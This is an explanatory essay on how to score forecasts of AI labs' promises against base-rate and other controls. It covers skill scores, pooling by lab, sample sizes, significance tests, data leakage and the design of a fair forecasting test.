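The sample's own rate is a demanding control because it scores better than any other constant forecast, although nobody could have used it in advance because it depends on later outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, suggest that a forecaster should have to beat the best possible unskilled forecast. Our forecaster passes that test among constant forecasts, scoring 0.154 against 0.21 for the sample's rate, where lower is better.

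Jolliffe and Stephenson also note that the skill score is no longer proper when the control uses the sample's own rate, because the outcomes then affect the control's score as well as the forecaster's. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of 20 independent promises has a 70% chance of being kept. If labs keep 18 of them, the control scores 0.09, and if they keep 14, it scores 0.21. The skill score divides by the control's score, so errors count more when labs do unusually well, and the forecaster gets the best average skill score by exaggerating to about 73%. If labs keep all 20, the control scores zero and the skill score is undefined. A control fixed in advance avoids both problems.

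An earlier rate may instead be out of date. In the example, labs had kept 60% of earlier promises but then kept 70% of these. The control's score is 0.01 worse as a result, so the forecaster looks better by comparison. Brier thought this was right because a forecaster who recognises that a period will be unusual deserves credit, even if they can't tell one day in it from another.

But forecasters deserve less of the credit when everyone can see the change. Barnston (2010) found that seasonal forecasts of temperature had more skill than forecasts of rain partly because they correctly gave warm seasons a higher probability as the climate warmed. They would have earned less credit for this if the control had used an up-to-date average. If labs have visibly become more punctual over two years, a scorer should update the control's rate each quarter, using only due-date cohorts that have already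 ended.

Siegert proposes comparing a forecaster with whatever forecast people would use if the forecaster were unavailable. He calls the average frequency "often a poor choice" of baseline because simple patterns in the data can improve on it. His example is a set of forecasts of European summer temperatures over 27 years. Their average error score was 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.215 for the long-term average, which gave them a skill of 36%. A rule that also took account of the previous summer scored 0.179, and using it as the baseline reduced the forecasts' skill to 23%.

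Predicting that a lab will do what it did last time is like using last summer's temperature to forecast this summer's. Meteorologists call a forecast of no change persistence. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* repeats the old finding that a weighted average of the base rate and persistence is more accurate than either alone. If labs keep 75% of their promises on average and the correlation between a lab's promises is 0.3, always saying 75% scores 0.188. Predicting with certainty that a lab will do the same as last time scores 0.263, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Weighting the base rate by 0.7 and the last outcome by 0.3 gives forecasts of 82.5% after a kept promise and 52.5% after a broken one, which score 0.171. A forecaster who used only this rule would have a skill of 9% over the base rate.

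A coin flip is a reasonable control when nobody has any data on the subject. Labs' promises now have at least a rough record, so a coin flip is too easy to beat. Taking the lab at its word is even easier to beat, but comparing a forecaster with that control shows whether the forecaster is worth consulting for readers who would otherwise believe the announcement.

The control must also date from the same day as the forecast. The 71% base rate for Anthropic's evaluator proposal applied when the company set the goal. By 6 December, with the promise still open, the rate had fallen to 62.5%, which is the right control for a forecast made that day. The forecaster's 70% will beat this control by 0.05 if Anthropic keeps the promise and lose by 0.10 if it doesn't. On average, the forecaster gains only if the true chance is above about 66%, halfway between 62.5% and 70%.

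Another problem is that forecasters who choose their own questions can skip the difficult ones. Karger and colleagues fill in each missing forecast with either 50% or the crowd's current estimate on a forecasting website, depending on the type of question. Someone scoring forecasts about labs' commitments can use the control's probability instead, so that a skipped question adds nothing to the forecaster's lead over the control.

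None of these comparisons accounts for the losses from mistakes. Briggs and Ruppert note in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations* that for yes-or-no decisions, the best naive choice depends on both the base rate and the losses from being wrong. Suppose a legislator loses 1 unit by preparing for a broken commitment and 4 units when a lab breaks a commitment they haven't prepared for. Preparing for all 20 commitments loses 20 units, and preparing for none loses 24. Following our forecaster, the legislator would prepare only for the six doubtful commitments and be unprepared for two failures, for a total loss of 14. But if each unprepared failure meant a loss of 10, even a 15% chance of failure would justify preparing, so the legislator would prepare for all 20 with or without the forecasts.

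### When one rate covers different labs

Suppose one lab keeps 90% of its promises and another keeps 30%, and a scorer tests forecasts on an equal number from each. The overall rate is 60%, so the control scores 0.24. A forecaster who knows only the two labs' rates says 90% for every promise by the first and 30% for every promise by the second. These forecasts score 0.09 and 0.21, or 0.15 on average. The skill is

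1 − 0.15/0.24 = 37.5%.

This is higher than the 30% in the example with 20 commitments, even though the forecaster cannot distinguish between commitments from the same lab.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated the same effect with an imaginary planet with two small islands. Nobody there can predict the weather, so the best possible forecast is each island's climatology, its usual range of temperatures. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and drew the forecasts at random from that island's climatology. They then scored the forecast chance of a temperature above zero against a single rate of 50% for both islands. When the islands had the same climate, the measured skill was zero, as it should be. As one island became warmer and the other colder, the measured skill rose steadily, though the forecasts were still random.

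Real forecasts can have this problem too. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of American rain forecasts using the equitable threat score, which rates yes-or-no forecasts and gives random guesses a score of zero. The score was about 0.415 when they calculated it for the whole country at once, but about 0.28 when they grouped places with similar rainfall, scored each group and averaged the results.

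By Siegert's standard, the two labs' rates belong in the control because anyone can get them by counting. One could argue that the forecaster still deserves credit for knowing which lab is reliable, since the forecasts would be a large improvement for a reader who had only the industry's overall rate. But the 37.5% misleads a reader who wants to know which of one lab's promises will fail, because the forecaster has no skill at predicting that.

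The remedy is to give each lab its own control. There are two ways to combine the results, and they can differ. Suppose a better forecaster scores 0.08 on the reliable lab's promises and 0.15 on the unreliable lab's:

| Method | Calculation | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| One control for both labs | 1 − 0.115/0.24 | 52% |
| A control for each lab, with the scores averaged first | 1 − 0.115/0.15 | 23% |
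| A skill score for each lab, averaged afterwards | (11% + 29%)/2 | 20% |

The second method gives more weight to the unreliable lab, because its promises are harder to predict and so produce larger errors. The third weights the labs equally, which Hamill and Juras think may be closer to what forecasters expect. But when there are few promises, one surprise can dominate the third method's average. The control's score is very small for a lab that usually keeps its promises, so a single surprise can make the skill hugely negative. The second method is therefore safer for the short records of AI labs.

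Hamill and Juras also recommend checking that the control gets a skill of zero. A scorer can do this before scoring anyone by entering each lab's own rate as if it were a forecast. A result of 37.5% would mean the comparison was wrong.

The wording of the questions can distort a pooled rate in a similar way. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that a base rate means little when "yes" stands for something different in every question. Suppose a tournament asks about ten of our 20 promises in the form "Will the lab keep it?" and about the other ten in the form "Will the lab fail?", and labs keep seven in each set. Ten of the 20 answers are then "yes", so the control's Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.25. The forecaster's score stays the same, because an 85% chance of success is a 15% chance of failure,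 but the apparent skill rises from 27% to 39%. A scorer should therefore rephrase every question so that "yes" means the lab kept its promise.

### Controls by lab and type of promise

Some labs are more reliable than others, and some types of promise are harder to keep, so the ideal control would have a separate rate for each combination of lab and promise type, such as one lab's policy papers or another's security projects. But this would leave very few cases in each combination. The 24 dated promises by AI companies in the earlier count include only three for Anthropic's documents and none for many other combinations.

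Small classes can make a control either too easy or too hard to beat. If the rate comes from earlier promises, chance will often make it wrong, and the control pays the penalty (p − f)². On average this adds f(1 − f)/n to its score, where n is the number of earlier promises. If the rate comes from the test promises themselves, it fits their accidents as well as their real pattern, which lowers the control's score by the same amount. The table shows the average effect when each promise independently has a 70% chance, with the skill of a forecaster who scores 0.154:

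| Promises in the class | Control from earlier promises | Skill | Control from the test promises | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.263 | 41% | 0.158 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.231 | 33% | 0.189 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.215 | 29% | 0.205 | 25% |

With four promises per class, the first control scores worse than a coin flip and the second scores almost as well as our forecaster. The second would score perfectly if each class had only one promise. Hamill and Juras therefore recommend calculating the control's rate from independent data or, failing that, from promises other than those being tested. In the 20-commitment example, if the control predicts each promise using the rate among the other 19, it scores 0.233 and the forecaster's skill is 34%.

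Whether a separate rate for each class is worth using depends on how much the classes' true rates differ. For the labs that keep 90% and 30% of their promises, two earlier promises from each are enough for separate rates to do better on average than a shared one. If the true rates are 75% and 65%, it takes at least 42 from each. No AI lab has a record that long, so small differences between labs are not a good reason to split them.

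Partial pooling avoids the choice between one shared rate and many unreliable ones. It gave a base rate of 71% for Anthropic's documents, although the company had delivered all three on time. Suppose the company then promises four more documents and publishes three on time. A control forecast of 100% for each document would score 0.25, while a forecast of 71% would score 0.19. The scorer has to fix the classes and the amount of pooling before the outcomes are known, or the choice of control becomes another way to adjust the result.

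A simple control can beat a better-informed forecaster. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2019) compared forecasts of unusually warm days in Hannover, Germany. It took the base rate from 1946 to 1978 and tested it on later years. It also tested a rule that used only the previous day's temperature, and a physical model of the global atmosphere. The physical model usually did best, but for some temperature thresholds the simple rule beat it until the researchers corrected the model's systematic errors. Someone with excellent sources inside a lab could lose to a simple control in the same way, by consistently expecting too much or too little.

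A scorer who is unsure how finely to divide the promises can report skill scores against both a broad control and a detailed one. The forecaster who scored 0.08 and 0.15 on the two labs had a skill score of 52% against the broad control and 23% against the detailed one. The 23% reflects the forecaster's judgment of individual promises, and the difference between the two scores comes from knowing each lab's usual reliability.

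## How much evidence shows that a forecaster beats the control

The forecaster with 30% skill beat the 60% control on 20 commitments, but luck can look like skill over so few. To check, a scorer works out the gain on each commitment, which is the control's squared error minus the forecaster's:

| Forecast | Outcome | Commitments | Gain on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Kept | 12 | 0.1375 |
| 85% | Not kept | 2 | −0.3625 |
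| 40% | Kept | 2 | −0.2000 |
| 40% | Not kept | 4 | 0.2000 |

The gains average 0.066, the difference between the two Brier scores. They vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.184, partly because one broken promise that the forecaster had trusted cancels the gain from two or three that went well. The standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves an average of 20 such gains, is 0.184/√20 = 0.041. The usual test statistic is the ratio of the average to its standard error:

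t = 0.066/0.041 = 1.6.

With 20 cases, t must exceed 2.09 to be significant at the 5% level. If the forecaster and the control were equally accurate in the long run, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 12% of the time. The 95% interval for the average gain runs from −0.02 to 0.15, so the true skill could be anywhere from −9% to 69%.

There is better evidence that the forecaster could tell which promises labs were more likely to keep. Labs kept 12 of the 14 promises that the forecaster put at 85%. If the same 20 forecasts had been assigned at random, the 85% group would have included at least 12 kept promises only about 4% of the time. But a forecaster can sort promises well without beating the control by much. The bolder forecaster, who said 100% and 0%, sorted them identically and beat the control by only 0.02.

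A result of t = 1.6 is also not evidence that the forecaster lacks skill, because a forecaster whose true skill matched this result would reach significance in only about one in three tests of 20 commitments.

### How many commitments a test needs

Researchers usually want a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level. The number of independent commitments this takes is roughly

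n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation/average gain)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For our forecaster this is 7.84 × (0.184/0.066)², or about 60.

The number rises steeply for forecasters who stay close to the control. If the control says c, the forecaster says P, and P is correct, the average gain is (P − c)² and the standard deviation is 2|P − c| × √(P(1 − P)). Against a control of 60%, the formula gives:

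| Forecast, if correct | Average gain | Commitments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.0025 | About 2,900 |
| 70% | 0.01 | About 660 |
| 80% | 0.04 | About 125 |
| 90% | 0.09 | About 30 |

The forecast of 70% for Anthropic's evaluator proposal was only 7.5 percentage points above its control. Showing that adjustments of this size help would take about 1,200 commitments, even if every adjustment was right.

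The smaller the gap between two forecasters, the more questions it takes to detect. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasters on identical questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was 20 points behind on Metaculus's scale, and 93 questions were enough to rule out luck. In spring 2026, it was 1.25 points behind over 99 questions, with an interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. Detecting a gap that small would take roughly 1,650 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time.

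Picking the better of two forecasters by their scores is risky. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster whose probabilities contained a lot of random error beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

All these numbers assume independent commitments. If commitments come in groups of four that share a deadline, and the gains within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9 and the number required rises from 60 to about 115. Grouping by lab is a bigger problem because there are so few labs. With five labs and a correlation of 0.1 between the gains at each one, the effective number of commitments can't exceed 5/0.1 = 50, which is below the 60 required, however many commitments the labs make. At a correlation of 0.05, a scorer would need about 145 commitments.

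However, a forecaster's gains over the control may be less correlated than the outcomes. When a lab has an unexpectedly good year, the forecaster gains on promises they rated above the control and loses on those they rated below it, so the gains and losses partly cancel. Giving each lab its own control also removes the correlation caused by lasting differences between labs.

The earlier count of AI companies' dated promises contains 24 that fell due in the 20 months from February 2025 to October 2026, or about 14 a year. At that rate, collecting 60 would take more than four years. But 16 of the 24 came from the Seoul pledge, and without those the rate falls to about five a year, so collecting 60 would take twelve years. A scorer who read everything the labs publish would find more. Anthropic's Risk Reports alone add two to four a year, but a company with a routine for such reports will probably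 publish most of them on time, so a forecaster could beat the control on them only slightly.

### Track records against simple rules

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares forecasters with a base-rate control on a set of AI labs' commitments. Wang and colleagues graded how far companies had fulfilled their White House commitments but did not collect forecasts. Evidence about whether forecasters can beat simple rules therefore has to come from other subjects.

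In the best-known test, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared political and economic experts with simple rules, such as predicting that a recent trend would continue, and the rules generally did better. According to Money Talks News' *Market Gurus Lose to a Coin Flip*, he collected more than 82,000 forecasts, and the experts did no better than ordinary people.

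Money Talks News also describes a study of 68 stock-market experts whose 6,582 public forecasts were right 46.9% of the time. If those forecasts were independent, bad luck would almost certainly not explain a result so far below half. But they all concerned the American stock market between 2005 and 2012, so a few large swings could have made most of the experts wrong at the same time. Similarly, if 50 people forecast the same 20 lab commitments, they make 1,000 forecasts about only 20 outcomes.

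Intelligence analysts have done much better than Tetlock's experts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, graded 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at telling which events would happen, and their main fault was too little confidence. But they chose what to forecast, so their questions may have been easier.

ForecastBench, the test of AI forecasting that Karger and colleagues designed, allows a comparison with a much stronger control. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and participants can see the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. They could simply copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, worked out what copying would have scored as of August 2026. The figures use the Brier Index, a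 rescaled Brier score on which higher is better and always saying 50% gets 50:

| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the market's probability | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market's probability | 68.1 |
| Copying the market's probability | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Cassi is an AI system that searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July, Cassi and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* went further, stating that AI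 forecasters now equal or beat the best people at standard forecasting questions.

Most participants would have done better to copy the market. Of 527 entries, Dominus found 442 that were significantly less accurate than the market's probability, and none that was significantly more accurate after allowing for the number of tests. (This comparison used the market's probability on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days fresher than the one participants saw and slightly more accurate.)

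The allowance is necessary because some forecasters in a large field will do well by luck. If 20 forecasters are each exactly as accurate as the control, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will beat it significantly at the 5% level. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who objected to testing AI systems every two weeks because "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Good Judgment has an interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the arithmetic is right.

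Without the allowance, two entries, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), beat the market significantly. The superforecasters' median scored 0.083 on 57 questions, against 0.100 for the market, which is a skill of 17%. Dominus argues that these two entries don't need the allowance because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human comparison group from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which people singled out because it had scored well on many of the same questions.

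A forecaster that loses to a market might still beat a base rate, since traders can use the news as well as the base rate. Ye and colleagues found that all 12 of their AI models trailed the market, with a Brier score of 0.546 for the best model and 0.498 for the market. If a market exists for a lab's promise, a scorer can use the market's probability as a second, harder control.

Two other studies are closer to the subject of AI labs but have no base-rate control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions about AI, climate and other risks. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

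The other is an Epoch AI analysis of a survey in which 421 people predicted AI developments in 2025. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. For three of them, the median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters, and OpenAI had not promised to raise any rating.

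### What can spoil a test

OpenAI removed the fourth risk category, persuasion, before the year ended, and the survey's organisers voided that question, for which the median forecast had been 40%. It would also be reasonable to count the answer as "no", since the rating never rose. The Brier score over the four questions would then be 0.233, better than a coin flip.

One verdict can matter just as much in a larger test. Suppose our forecaster also grades the 20 commitments. They had rated two of the broken ones 85% likely to be kept, and they decide that one of these came close enough to count as kept. That raises t from 1.6 to 2.6 and makes the result significant.

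Leaving promises out distorts the result even more. If the forecaster drops both of those failures because the outcomes were "disputed", the skill over the remaining 18 promises is 56% and t is 4.1. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally look harder for faults in a question they got wrong.

Forecasters can also skip questions. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, two AI forecasters had average scores high enough for the top five, but answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. They may have been very good or just lucky. Metaculus ranks entrants by total score, which rewards answering more questions.

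AI models bring a further problem, because their training data may include the outcomes, or a web search may return articles that report them. A model with no skill that has access to the outcomes of six of the 20 commitments, and forecasts 60% for the rest, will have an average skill of 30%, the same as our forecaster. Testing a model only on events after its stated training cutoff gives partial protection. Karger and colleagues warn that these dates can be inaccurate and that later rounds of training may add newer facts, so ForecastBench uses only questions that nobody can answer yet.

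Testing models on past events is much faster, and careful researchers can limit the leakage. Lu gave models summaries of news articles about 334 past questions, using a date filter to exclude articles published too late. For another 130 questions, she collected the articles on the day each question opened, so no later edit could reveal the answer. The models did about equally well on both sets, which suggests the filter worked. Ye and colleagues limited searches by date and also screened out events whose outcomes had leaked into the text.

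These precautions cannot remove what a model learned in training. For example, a current model's training data may well include reports that xAI missed its May 2025 deadline for publishing a revised safety framework. The 24 promises that have already fallen due are therefore suitable for estimating a base rate, but not for testing new AI models.

Finally, a scorer can produce a false success by choosing when to stop. Suppose the forecaster and the control are equally accurate, and the scorer plans to grade 60 commitments. If the scorer tests for a difference after every 12 and stops at the first significant result, the chance of wrongly declaring one of them better rises from 5% to about 14%. To keep that chance at 5% across all five tests, the scorer can require a p-value below about 0.016 on each.

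### A fair test

The safest design is to make every choice before anyone knows the outcomes:

| When | What the organisers do |
|---|---|
| Before the start | Publish the list of labs and forecasters, the kinds of promise that count, the formula for the control and the date of the final analysis |
| Within a week of each new commitment | Add it to a public list, with its original wording, its date and a resolution rule |
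| Two weeks after the commitment | Publish the control's probability and every forecaster's |
| Halfway to the due date | Collect and publish a second set of forecasts, with an updated control |
| After the due date | Have two independent graders, who have not seen the forecasts, give a verdict |
| On the final date | Score every item on the list and publish all the data |

The main result should use only the first set of forecasts. A second forecast for the same promise adds no new outcome, so counting both would make the sample look twice as large as it is. Comparing the two sets still shows whether forecasters learn anything from following the news.

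Employees of a lab should not forecast whether it will keep its commitments, since they may be able to influence the outcome. They also know things that outsiders don't, so their scores wouldn't show how well an outsider can forecast.

The organisers should also show how much any unknown verdicts could change the result. Our forecaster might have given 85% to each of two further promises whose outcomes nobody could establish. Its average gain would then be 0.073 if the labs had kept both and 0.027 if they had kept neither. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after making it. This would leave graders with fewer unknowns, although they would still have to check the reports.

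The organisers could raise the limit on the effective sample by starting with all 20 companies that signed the Seoul pledge instead of only the five frontier labs. They could also include dated data-centre projects, such as the 140 that Sightline Climate listed for 2026, which would supply more outcomes in one year than the labs' own promises have in two. But a forecaster who can predict construction delays may know nothing about policy papers, so forecasts about these projects need a separate score.

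A test that runs for four years will also outlast any AI model that enters it. The organisers can instead test a fixed procedure, such as giving the newest model from a named company the same instructions and the same access to news each time. Metaculus does something similar with its own AI forecasters, which have used nearly the same instructions since 2024. The result would then describe the procedure, and an improvement over the four years could come from better models. Human forecasters change less from year to year, but they can start using AI models, so the organisers should ask them to record whether they did.
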